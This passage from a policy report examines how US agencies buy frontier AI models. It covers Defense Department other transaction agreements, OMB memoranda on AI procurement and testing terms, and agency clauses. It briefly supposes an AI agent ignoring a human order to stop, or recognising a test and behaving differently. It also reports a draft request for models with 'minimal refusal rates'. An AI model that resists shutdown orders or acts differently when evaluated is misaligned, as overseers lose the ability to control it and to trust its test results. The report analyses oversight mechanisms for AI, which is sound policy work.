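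Tillipman called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in an interview for *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026). She also pointed out that whistleblower law does not protect a company from losing its contracts because it answered Congress. But *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order* (Ahdout, 2026) warns that Congress could hold a company in contempt if it follows the White House's instructions. If the order stands, a frontier developer could have to choose between these risks when a committee asks about safety tests it ran for an agency.

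### Applying the test to model evaluations

If a president ordered agencies not to buy a frontier model until CAISI had evaluated the version on sale, the government would argue that any sensible buyer inspects a product before paying for it, and that an unreliable model costs agencies money in errors, repairs and security breaches. A shared evaluation could also be cheaper. In a hypothetical case where twenty agencies would each spend $1 million on their own tests, a single $5 million evaluation would save $15 million.

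The evaluation is more closely connected to purchasing than the vaccine mandate was, because it concerns the product itself and not the health of the supplier's workers. The order might even satisfy the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading, since it would tell agencies how to choose what they buy. The 1994 law that limits unusual terms in commercial purchases exempts clauses that implement an executive order.

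A challenger would attack the evaluation's scope. CAISI might test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon when the agency buying the model only wants it to summarise documents. Such a test may benefit the public, but it is only weakly linked to the cost or quality of the agency's purchase. The government could answer that *Kahn* accepted indirect, long-term savings, but that might not be enough outside the D.C. and Tenth Circuits.

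The challenger could add that developers sell much the same model to everyone, so a condition on federal sales would in practice regulate the whole industry. Under the major questions doctrine, that would require clear permission from Congress. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use purchasing power to make all models safer, because the more an order changes the private market, the easier it is to argue that the president is regulating that market and not just buying from it.

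An order would also have a stronger legal basis if it applied to a developer that sells directly to agencies than if it applied to one whose model is built into an integrator's product. Liberty Mutual's case would not fully protect the second developer, because the government would receive the model as part of the product, whereas it did not receive Liberty Mutual's insurance. But a developer that only supplied an integrator's internal office tools could make much the same argument as the insurer.

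A president could rely partly on FISMA instead, as OMB did for the software attestation. FISMA would suit a test of whether attackers can make a model reveal an agency's data, but it would be a poor basis for a general alignment requirement, because much of a model's behaviour has little to do with information security.

An order that covered only the versions agencies buy, and the risks that arise when agencies use them, would probably survive in most courts. An order that made a developer submit every model it releases, including those it never sells to the government, would be much more vulnerable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so they could bring a challenge in the Ninth Circuit, which has read the Act most narrowly. Conflicting rulings could also add to fragmentation. According to Wiley's newsletter, the vaccine mandate was at one point in force in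 some regions and unenforceable in others.

None of these legal tests favours requiring safeguards over removing them. A president could order agencies to buy only models without safeguards, arguing that refusals waste officials' time, and a court would ask the same question about economy and efficiency.

Congress could settle much of the uncertainty by amending the Procurement Act or legislating on a particular requirement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* notes. Congress has done the latter before, when it moved in a defence authorisation act to block any executive order that would make contractors disclose their political spending.

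## Other transaction agreements and the first contracts with frontier developers, 1958 to 2025

The Department of Defense used other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are generally outside the FAR, for its 2025 deals with four frontier developers. An OTA can require demanding evaluations without a rulemaking or an executive order. But it binds only the company that signs it, and the public rarely sees the full text.

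### From the Space Act to a permanent power

Other transaction agreements take their name from the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, which let the new agency, NASA, enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements and "other transactions". Congress did not define the last category, so NASA could use it for arrangements that did not fit an ordinary purchase.

GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) traces the Department of Defense's similar powers to 1989, when Congress temporarily let DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, use OTAs for research. Congress made the research power permanent in 1991, let DARPA use OTAs for prototypes in 1993 and extended the prototype power to the military departments in 1996. The prototype power remained temporary until November 2015, when Congress made it permanent and made it easier to move from a successful prototype to production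 without a new competition.

The main purpose was to attract companies that avoided defence work because of its slow awards, special accounting systems and demands for intellectual property. In 2022 Congress defined a prototype project broadly enough to include a pilot or a new defence use of commercial technology. A developer can therefore supply a "prototype" based on a model it already sells commercially.

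In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made OTAs the default for programmes on the department's software acquisition pathway. GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026) describes spending as steady, so the order did not produce an immediate surge.

### Conditions, exemptions and the laws that remain

Section 4021 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers basic, applied and advanced research. An older version, reproduced by Justia (2013), reserved research OTAs for projects where a standard agreement was "not feasible or appropriate". Section 4022 covers prototypes and exempts them from that test. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a prototype OTA must instead meet one of four conditions:

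- at least one nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution participates to a significant extent;
- all significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least one third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

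A company of any size or age is "nontraditional" if, for at least the past year, it has not performed a defence contract subject to full coverage under the federal cost accounting standards. GAO classes Microsoft as nontraditional, although the company received $1.7 billion through OTAs in four years. A frontier developer can qualify in the same way and not have to pay a share of the cost.

Larger agreements need more senior approval. The head of the contracting office must approve a prototype expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million. If the expected cost is above $500 million, a more senior official must approve the prototype and the department must give Congress 30 days' notice. The department can award follow-on production without competition if it chose the prototype's participants competitively and they completed the project successfully.

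| Subject | FAR contract | Prototype OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Standard clauses, with limited room for additions | The parties negotiate them |
| Competition | Detailed rules, with listed exceptions | Competitive procedures as far as practicable |
| Cost accounting standards | Apply to larger noncommercial contracts | Do not apply |
| Talks with bidders | Restricted during a formal competition | Officials and companies can revise drafts together |
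| Termination | The government can end the contract alone, while the company generally cannot | Depends on the agreement, and some let either side withdraw |
| Disputes | Contract Disputes Act | Whatever procedure the parties include |

The exemption from accounting standards matters less for AI models than for missiles, because a FAR contract for a commercial product is usually exempt from those standards too. For a frontier developer, an other transaction agreement differs from a FAR contract mainly in which terms are negotiable and how disputes are handled.

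Several laws still apply to OTAs, including the False Claims Act and the procurement ethics rules that restrict the disclosure of rivals' bids. If payments exceed $5 million, the agreement must generally let GAO examine the participants' records. These records could in principle include test records. However, the law exempts companies with no recent agreement that allows a government audit, and the contracting office can waive the requirement if it notifies Congress.

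### Fast growth and poor records

The department committed $1.8 billion through prototype and production OTAs in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Prototype agreements accounted for 90 percent of the $62.9 billion committed from 2021 to 2024. The department lacks reliable data on what happens after a prototype succeeds. Its 2023 report to Congress listed 48 production contracts as FAR contracts that had followed prototype OTAs, but GAO found that only seven were FAR contracts and most of the others were OTAs.

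This gap matters for safety requirements because a term in a prototype agreement does not automatically carry over into a new production contract. Of the 18 weapon programmes GAO examined, ten had moved or planned to move to FAR contracts, partly for their standard protections and better information on costs. An AI programme that made the same change would have to write its evaluation term into the new contract.

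Consortia make the records harder to follow. A consortium is a group of companies and research institutions, usually run by a management organisation that distributes government projects among the members. About half of the prototype money went through consortia. In June 2022 the government added fields to its contract database to identify the members doing the work. That September GAO reported that the department had not systematically tracked which consortia received awards. GAO later checked records from fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found that the department had completed the new fields correctly in 84 percent of them. The rest, worth about $911 million, listed the management organisation instead. If a consortium member built a frontier model into its project, the public record might not identify either the member or the developer.

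### The four agreements of 2025

OpenAI received the first agreement in June 2025. On July 14 the department announced three more, with Anthropic, Google and xAI (through AIQ Phase LLC). The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's central AI office, signed all four. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, and the stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out tasks in several steps (CDAO, 2025).

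An agreement's ceiling is the most it can pay, while an obligation is money the government has legally committed but may pay later. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists an obligation of $1,999,998 for each of the three July awards, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported the same pattern for OpenAI. The department therefore committed about $8 million at signing across the four agreements, or 1 percent of their combined $800 million ceiling.

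The OpenAI figure had barely changed by March 31, 2026. The record on HigherGov, a procurement database, shows about $2 million in total obligations and an end date extended to June 2027. It also lists OpenAI as a large business, with significant nontraditional participation and no funding from outside the government.

The ceiling is thus a poor measure of the department's bargaining power. Suppose a developer earns a 50 percent margin and an evaluation programme would cost it $5 million. The $2 million obligation would earn it only $1 million, so it would refuse the programme if it expected no further orders. It would accept if it expected more than $10 million in total sales, a twentieth of the ceiling. The department's bargaining power in 2025 came mostly from the prospect of later orders.

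The developers agreed to supply more than software. Anthropic described building prototypes adapted to the department's data, working with defence experts on how adversaries might use AI, and exchanging performance data. The Washington Times quotes OpenAI's plans to help with service members' health care, acquisition data and cyber defence.

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit later produced more than 400 pages of contract documents. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to share information on their models' performance, advise on the department's AI strategy and take part in simulated exercises. They also agreed to forecast the risks of upcoming models so the department could avoid surprises and reduce those risks.

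Risk forecasting is the closest thing to a safety requirement in the released text. It gives the department earlier warning, but the developer produces the forecast, which sets no threshold for passing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report their own risks creates a conflict of interest, and argued for independent assessment instead.

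The government heavily redacted many of the documents, including the descriptions of later deliverables, so the public can't tell whether the agreements require outside evaluation, notice of model changes or incident reports. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026 contains a section on "System Oversight", but the government withheld the section's entire text. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, though the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

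The usage terms are just as unclear. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) reports that Anthropic has said its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as uses. The company and the department fell out over such limits in 2026.

The final text of the OpenAI agreement is also disputed. One released document included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which would have weakened a safeguard. OpenAI told The Intercept (2026) that this was an earlier draft from the department and that the signed agreement left the language out. The request for documents covered only final contracts, however, and none of the released pages was marked as a draft. If OpenAI's account is right, it successfully resisted the department's demand to weaken a safeguard, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the complete agreement.

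### One evaluation term under both systems

Suppose the department wants to know whether an AI agent stops when a person tells it to. An invented term could read:

> At least 30 days before a new model version enters government use, the developer shall give CAISI access to that exact version. CAISI will run 1,000 tasks that the developer has not seen, and an authorised user will order the model to stop during each one. The version may enter use only if the model stops every time.

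This is an alignment requirement with a measurable result. If the model passes, the department can be 95 percent confident that it would ignore the order in fewer than about 3 of every 1,000 similar cases. The result would be much weaker evidence about situations unlike the test, or about a model that recognised the test and behaved differently.

The developer would probably ask for a second attempt. A model that ignores the order once in 1,000 cases has only a 37 percent chance of passing the first time. One retest on new tasks would raise its chance to 60 percent. A worse model, which ignores the order once in 200 cases, would have about a 1 percent chance over both attempts. The department could therefore allow one retest without weakening the requirement much.

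Under an OTA, officials could negotiate the test tasks, the retest and the protection of the developer's secrets directly with the company. They could also define a successful prototype as one that passes the test. The law allows follow-on production without competition only after successful completion, so the developer would have a strong reason to pass. The department would need a separate arrangement with CAISI, because its agreement with the developer would not oblige CAISI to run the test.

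In a commercial purchase under the FAR, the contracting officer would first face the 1994 preference for customary commercial terms. If private customers do not normally insist on this test, the officer might need a waiver or an executive order requiring it. The solicitation would have to state the test for all bidders, and a company could protest before bidding that the test restricted competition more than the agency's needs justified. The officer would also need to include the test from the start, because changing a commercial contract generally requires both sides' agreement.

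Under either instrument, the department could enforce the testing requirement by keeping the old version in use until the new one passed. This is stronger than a penalty after deployment because it prevents the untested version from reaching users. But the department would need control over updates, because if the developer could replace the model on its own servers without approval, officials might learn of the change only afterwards.

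An OTA could also tie a fixed payment to a passing result. Because only $2 million was committed, the developer would probably care less about losing a payment than about losing a production award. Under a FAR contract, the department could reject a version that did not meet the contract's terms, withhold payment for it and, in a serious case, terminate the contract for cause. The department could also record the failure in the company's performance history, which other agencies consult.

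If the model failed one task and the developer argued that CAISI's order to stop was ambiguous, a FAR contract would let the developer submit a claim to the contracting officer, then appeal the decision to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Tillipman explains that a contractor typically has to keep working during the dispute and that its remedy is usually money. The department could keep using the old version while the case continued.

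The Contract Disputes Act does not cover OTAs, so the agreement would have to provide a procedure for disputes. It might send the recorded test to a panel of three technical experts, who would have ten days to decide whether the order was clear. That would suit a disagreement about a test better than a court case lasting months or years. But if the parties left the procedure out, the developer might have to sue with less certainty about which court rules applied. If the agreement let either side withdraw, the developer could also leave instead of accepting the result.

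Neither instrument would let an outsider enforce the test if the department waived it. A commander who wanted the new version urgently could ask for an exception, and the developer would have little reason to object.

### Speed, secrecy and the next buyer

An OTA is attractive for a requirement this specific because a negotiator can try the requirement with one developer before anyone writes a general rule. It can also be quick. GAO found award times of about one to 16 months in the programmes it reviewed, and an earlier review of agreements for COVID-19 vaccines found one that took 27 days. But speed depends on how the office runs the process. The department's guide warns that OTAs can take longer than FAR contracts because the parties may have to negotiate every term.

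Agencies also need experienced officials to use OTAs. One defence organisation told GAO that it had turned down requests for production OTAs because it lacked qualified staff. An official without technical help might accept a weak test that a standard clause would have ruled out. In its 2026 audit of AI purchases, GAO repeated its warning that OTAs can reduce accountability and transparency.

Secrecy makes the work harder to repeat. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* reports that OTAs do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site, and that the government has begun requiring a login for award data that anyone could once read anonymously. Even a complete award record gives the price and dates but not the evaluation terms.

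In October 2025, within four months of the central AI office's agreement with OpenAI, U.S. Cyber Command signed a separately negotiated one-year OTA with the company for "AI platform training". HigherGov lists $3.5 million in obligations, more than the central AI office had committed under its agreement. No public document shows whether Cyber Command reused any of the earlier terms.

The office that negotiated the four agreements of 2025 could have reduced this problem by offering all four developers the same evaluation term, so that none had to fear its rivals faced an easier test. The Intercept found provisions common to all four agreements, so the office had already persuaded these competitors to accept some of the same language. The department could publish such a term as a model clause while keeping the test tasks and results secret. Cyber Command or a civilian agency could then copy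 the clause, although a civilian agency buying under the FAR would still have to justify it as a term in a commercial purchase.

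## AI purchasing rules by memorandum and what agencies did with them, 2020 to 2026

While the Department of Defense negotiated with frontier developers one at a time, the White House tried to steer most other AI purchases through OMB memoranda. OMB issued five on AI between March 2024 and December 2025, under two presidents. The terms it asked agencies to set for suppliers were most demanding in September 2024. The next administration withdrew the terms for general-purpose models soon after they took effect.

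### Principles for agencies, 2020 to early 2024

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government, on December 3, 2020. *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a memorandum for the Department of the Interior (McInerny and Brandon, 2026), describes the order as a set of principles for how agencies design, develop, acquire and use AI. Agencies were to keep an inventory of their AI uses and, among other things, use AI that was accurate, secure and regularly monitored. The order placed no direct requirements on suppliers. A company could sell an agency an untested model without breaching the order, although the agency might have breached it by using the model.

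The Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation law of December 23, 2022, directed OMB to develop an "initial means" of making AI contracts match its guidance for agencies. The Act left most of the terms to OMB, which took 21 months to work them out. It also exempted common commercial products that merely contain AI, such as a word processor. Agencies still apply that exemption in 2026, and it could allow them to buy ordinary software containing a frontier model without any AI terms in the contract. However, OMB has read the exemption narrowly, and treats a word processor bought mainly for its AI functions as probably subject to the AI contract rules.

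The first of the five memoranda, M-24-10 of March 28, 2024, dealt mainly with agencies' own conduct. It created two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, for systems that could affect people's legal rights or physical safety. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to follow minimum practices for both, such as checking whether a system's performance was declining. They also had to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls such tools "intermediate instruments" because they convert broad principles into structures and procedures that officials can act on. Agencies needed their suppliers' help to follow some of the minimum practices. M-24-10 recommended that agencies get documentation from vendors but left detailed contract terms to a later memorandum.

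Two outside groups also made purchasing proposals that spring. In *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, argued that agencies should build risk checks into every stage of a purchase, from planning to monitoring after the award. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed using procurement rules to make contractors follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. CSET used the defence cybersecurity rules as its precedent.

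The CSET proposal would have given suppliers one text to follow and a legal duty to follow it. In the precedent, defence contractors had promised to meet NIST's cybersecurity standard, but many did not. NIST's AI framework would be harder still to enforce, because it describes how an organisation should manage risk and contains few requirements that an auditor could mark as met or unmet. OMB's next memorandum came closer to the first proposal. In it, OMB promised only to work with members of the FAR Council to consider what further policy was needed.

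### The terms of September 2024

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued that memorandum, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024). She told agencies what to write into their contracts, with the strictest terms for two kinds of purchase.

For AI that affected rights or safety, contracts had to give the agency enough access and time to test the system in real conditions, or require the supplier to provide test results detailed enough to verify. An agency that ran its own evaluation had to use its own data, which the supplier should not be able to see. Contracts could not forbid the agency from disclosing how it tested or what it found, which would have let one agency warn another about a faulty product.

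Agencies also had to include, "to the greatest extent practicable", a contract term requiring suppliers to report serious incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, or on another timely schedule that reflected its severity. Each agency would define a serious incident for itself, so a supplier with twenty federal customers might have faced twenty definitions, though Young expected the agencies to coordinate.

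Agencies were also to consider requiring the supplier to monitor its system and correct unwanted behaviour, for instance by retraining the model. Another term for them to consider would require each new version to meet performance standards before the supplier deployed it, or require the supplier to return to the previous version if the new one fell short.

The second kind of purchase was general-purpose generative AI that several parts of an agency would use, or that agencies could order through a shared contract such as the Multiple Award Schedule. Most direct sales by frontier developers would probably have fallen into this group. Here the contract had to make the supplier:

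- document how it trained and evaluated the model;
- use best practices to prevent false, illegal, violent or otherwise harmful output;
- provide the results of testing before and after release;
- provide the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model fail, including any by outsiders;
- explain what it had done about the problems it found.

The documentation had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the basis for the supplier's conclusions and, where practicable, to reproduce the results. Young encouraged agencies to ask for tests in nine areas of risk, including dangerous advice, false statements, breaches of information security, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Agencies could accept reports from the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, as part of the evidence, so a developer could have gone through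 one government evaluation and used the report with many customers.

These disclosure terms were demanding, but they set no minimum level of safety for a model. A developer could have reported poor red-teaming results and still met the requirement, leaving the agency to decide whether to buy. The terms also went well beyond the buyer's needs, since tests for weapons information would have served the public more than most of the agencies buying a model.

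These terms had almost no time to work. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to bring existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into line. For most other purchases, including general-purpose models, the memorandum took effect on March 23, 2025, 180 days after its release. It then covered contracts from new solicitations, and existing contracts when an agency exercised an option to renew or extend them. GAO records that an executive order rescinded both 2024 memoranda in January 2025, while the Energy Department says the replacement memoranda of April 3 rescinded them. If the Energy Department's date is right, the red-teaming terms were in force for eleven days.

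### The replacements of April 2025

The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President). It also replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22, which covers buying AI. Lynne Parker, a White House science official, said the revisions would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (White House, 2025). Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said bureaucracy and outdated purchasing had caused a widening gap in agencies' adoption of AI.

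The 2024 memoranda can explain little of that gap. Agencies reported more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, and the purchasing terms took effect only at the end of that period or later. Barbaccia's complaint applies better to older procurement rules, and officials at several agencies made the same complaint to GAO's auditors.

M-25-21 merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact AI", which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to essential services or human safety. M-25-22 kept much of the earlier approach to purchasing. According to GAO's summary, it calls for agencies to bring technical, legal and purchasing staff together, research the market, and include contract terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. The memo also directs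 agencies to include terms on testing and risk management.

The clearest change is weaker wording. M-24-18 said agencies "must" use their own data when independently evaluating a system that affected rights or safety, while M-25-22 says they "should". M-25-22 also encourages agencies to test products before an award, but GAO's summary of it mentions neither red-teaming results nor a deadline for reporting incidents. A contracting officer can still require both, but no longer has an instruction to cite when a supplier objects that its other federal customers do not ask for them.

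### The "woke AI" order and M-26-04

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids a model to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. McCarter & English (2026), a law firm, notes that the principles can also extend to other kinds of AI model.

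This was the first alignment requirement that a president ordered agencies to put into contracts for AI models generally. OMB turned it into instructions on December 11, 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request four things whenever they seek to buy a language model:

1. An acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of the product.
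2. A model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and their mitigation, and test scores.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides.
4. A way for users to send feedback about output that violates the principles, for which an ordinary email inbox is enough.

Frontier developers generally publish the first three documents already, so complying takes them very little effort and the leverage condition is easy to meet. For the same reason, the minimum is unlikely to change how they build or test models. It may affect smaller vendors and resellers more, because they have to obtain the documents from someone else.

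M-26-04 also lets agencies request more information, including the system prompts that guide a model's answers, the kinds of output its filters block, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. The optional list includes red-teaming, but only to guard against bias. An agency could comply fully with the memorandum without asking whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers.

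Vought warns agencies that a reseller or integrator can supply only the information the developer is willing to share. He also asks them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, such as a model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training. Agencies had to apply the principles to new purchases at once, update their policies by March 11, 2026, and, where practicable, amend existing contracts before extending them. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there.

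Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is fair, because the memorandum does not require agencies to run their own tests. However, M-26-04 supplements rather than replaces M-25-22, which still recommends independent testing.

The table follows the main safety terms through these changes.

| Safety term | M-24-18, September 2024 | M-25-22, April 2025 | Added by M-26-04, December 2025 |
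|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with data the supplier cannot see | Required, where practicable, for independent evaluations of AI that affects rights or safety | Recommended | Nothing |
| Red-teaming results | Required for general-purpose generative AI | Absent from GAO's summary | Optional, and only about bias |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours or another timely period, where practicable | Absent from GAO's summary | A channel for users' complaints about biased or untruthful output |
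| Notice of new AI features | Recommended | Kept | Agencies should consider asking for updated documents |
| Standards for new versions, or a return to the old one | For agencies to consider | Kept in Interior's terms of 2026 | Nothing |
| Documents on training and evaluation | Required for general-purpose generative AI | More transparency for high-impact uses | A model, system or data card for every language model |
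| Safeguards against harmful output | Required for general-purpose generative AI | Absent from GAO's summary | Agencies may ask what the filters block |

Documentation requirements survived best, probably because they cost suppliers little and neither administration objected to them. The terms under which an agency would have learned of a dangerous failure, before or after release, became optional or disappeared.

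### Thirteen purchases under audit

GAO's report on AI acquisitions, GAO-26-107859 of April 2026, shows how agencies were buying AI while these rules changed above them. The auditors examined 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements from between September 2018 and February 2025, and they also interviewed officials at a fifth agency, the Department of Commerce. The purchases ranged from facial recognition at airports to software that detects seizures. Officials at all five agencies described six problems:

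- They had too little access to technical experts.
- They struggled to secure rights over data and intellectual property.
- Normal purchasing was too slow for AI.
- They found it hard to define requirements and write contract terms.
- They did not know how best to test AI before and after an award.
- They could not predict what it would cost.

Several of these problems make the others worse. Officials on a VA project that helps process benefit claims said they lacked the technical knowledge to set good criteria for choosing a vendor. FEMA could not share its damage assessments with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the data rights at the start. VA leaders said an ordinary contract could take two years to award, and that by then the agency was no longer buying anything new.

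Slow purchasing also explains why FEMA could not require testing of its planning tool after the award. The tool used generative AI to help local communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. Officials would have missed their deadlines if they had waited for a new contract, so they ordered from an existing one on GSA's schedule. GAO treats this as a trade-off between speed and control. The case also shows a risk of central buying, because a requirement missing from a shared catalogue is missing for every agency that orders from it. If the schedule contract had included a testing option, FEMA could have required tests without waiting for a new contract.

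An agency can reject a purchase over price before anyone discusses safety. The Army received proposals to put targeting software into a new combat vehicle for about $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. It rejected them and looked for cheaper licences. An agency in that position may prefer to use its bargaining power to get a lower price rather than safety terms.

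Some offices did better by testing products before making large commitments. Maven's officials gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products first, so a vendor could still lose the main order during testing. GSA said it was testing models for reliability before awarding multiyear USAi contracts. Any agency could use this method under existing rules.

None of the policies at the four agencies in the review required staff to record what they learned from AI purchases. In January 2023, VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. VA did not record the lessons, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. Officials at all four agencies said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

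OMB had already told a council of agencies' chief AI officers to identify lessons and sample clauses to collect and share (M-24-18), and had told agencies to share such material through an online repository run by GSA (M-25-22). As of September 2025, the Department of Defense was still developing a set of standard AI clauses called for in its June 2022 strategy. GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require staff to collect lessons and send them to the repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

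The audit supports only limited conclusions. GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, drawing on public inventories, news reports and officials' suggestions, and it states that the sample does not represent all federal AI purchasing. Only four of the cases used generative AI. Every contract predates M-25-22, so the findings cannot show whether that memorandum works. GAO identified the six problems by selecting those that most of the agencies raised and then checking them with the rest. This method shows that the problems are common but does not measure how much harm they do. The finding about lessons is better supported because the auditors confirmed it by reading the agencies' policies.

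### How agencies carried out M-26-04

M-26-04 is a fairer test of whether an OMB memorandum can produce a uniform requirement, because every agency received the same text and deadline. The Department of the Interior acted first, in late January 2026. The Department of Energy issued its instructions on May 8, about two months after the deadline. GSA drafted a third version for its own contracts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains that, under this draft, a company's duties depend on its role in supplying the model.

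Interior wrote no standard clause. McInerny and Brandon tell contracting officers to ensure that each contract contains terms that meet M-26-04, consulting the department's lawyers where needed, so two officers in the same department could write different obligations for the same model. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) supplies a full clause, which officers must insert as written.

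| | OMB's M-26-04 | Interior | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Instruction to agencies | List of terms for officers to draft | Mandatory clause |
| Bias testing | Agencies may ask for the vendor's results | Enough information to judge compliance | Vendor must test, and must re-verify compliance every year |
| Red-teaming | Optional, about bias | Not mentioned | Information on any adversarial testing, on request |
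| New versions | Updated documents to be considered | Meet performance standards or return to the old version | Advance written notice of material changes |
| Subcontractors | Agencies to allow for what intermediaries can obtain | Not mentioned | Bound at every tier |
| If the vendor fails to comply | Termination if it refuses to correct the fault | Material terms to be identified in the contract | Time to correct the fault, then withheld payment, suspended functions, a poor performance record or termination |

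The Department of Energy's clause requires much more than OMB did. Its red-teaming term covers all adversarial testing before deployment, including tests unrelated to bias, so an officer could use it to ask about weapons or hacking. The supplier must also give notice of changes likely to affect the safety of a model's output, not just its neutrality. These two terms restore, under the heading of unbiased AI, part of what the 2024 memorandum had required. But the red-teaming term only requires the supplier to describe testing it has performed, not to do any.

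Energy's clause also defines neutrality differently from OMB's. OMB's version, taken from the executive order, forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments. Under Energy's, a system "will not systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. A developer whose model leans to one side unintentionally could argue that it meets OMB's standard, but it would fail Energy's. Energy's standard is easier for a buyer to test because it concerns the model's behavior rather than the developer's intent. It is also harder to meet, since people disagree about which answers are neutral.

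The clause is unclear about who writes the tests. It calls for evaluations on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", a phrase that seems to combine two drafts. A contractor that writes the questions can choose ones its model answers well, but if the government writes them, the department needs staff who can do it. Either way, the contractor runs the evaluation and gives the department a summary when asked, so the weakness Hickok found in OMB's memorandum remains.

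Energy's clause binds subcontractors at every tier, but it does not apply to the largest part of the department's work, the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run the national laboratories. The department said the policy was hard to apply to research and promised further guidance. The letter is also inconsistent about which other contracts it covers. Its scope section limits it to purchases in which AI is a "predominant function", while the instruction attached to the clause refers to several kinds of service contract "involving AI systems". An integrator that uses a language model for a small part of a large job could reasonably read the first passage as excluding it and the second as covering it.

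Interior took a different approach to risk. In its memorandum, the department asks staff to test products when choosing a supplier, as far as feasible, and its term on new versions repeats the 2024 term almost word for word. But it also tells staff to explore rewards, including bonuses, for "responsible risk acceptance" that speeds up a purchase. Such a bonus gives officials a personal reason to skip tests that would delay an award, unless the department also counts testing as part of responsible risk acceptance.

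Other agencies may have no separate policy. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memoranda*, the obvious list for a supplier to check, included nothing on M-26-04 as of its July 17, 2026 update. Commerce may have issued its instructions elsewhere.

M-26-04 produced a common aim and a common minimum set of documents, but little else that was uniform for suppliers. Agencies quote or paraphrase the same two principles, and a developer can send all of them the same model card. They differ on what the supplier must test, how often, for whom, and what happens if the model fails. OMB made these differences likely by leaving the stronger terms optional and supplying no template clause. The memorandum mentions sample terms that GSA was developing, but OMB promised them only "when available", while giving agencies three months to update their own policies.

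These differences probably still add little expense for a frontier developer. Most of the Department of Energy's extra requirements concern records that a careful developer keeps anyway, and one annual bias evaluation costs little compared with training a model. The expense would grow if many agencies each approved their own test questions. It would become a burden much sooner for a small integrator, which would also depend on the developer for most of the answers.

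The differences may outlast the instruction that led to them. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it. Energy's letter has no end date, and its clause will remain in contracts already signed.

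## The FAR overhaul and the return to central buying, 2025 to 2026

While agencies were writing different versions of the unbiased AI terms, the Trump administration was moving more of their buying to GSA and shortening the FAR, their shared rulebook. Central buying lets one negotiator represent more of the government's demand. A shorter FAR has fewer standard terms, so individual contracting officers may have to write the missing ones themselves.

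### Orders to buy through GSA

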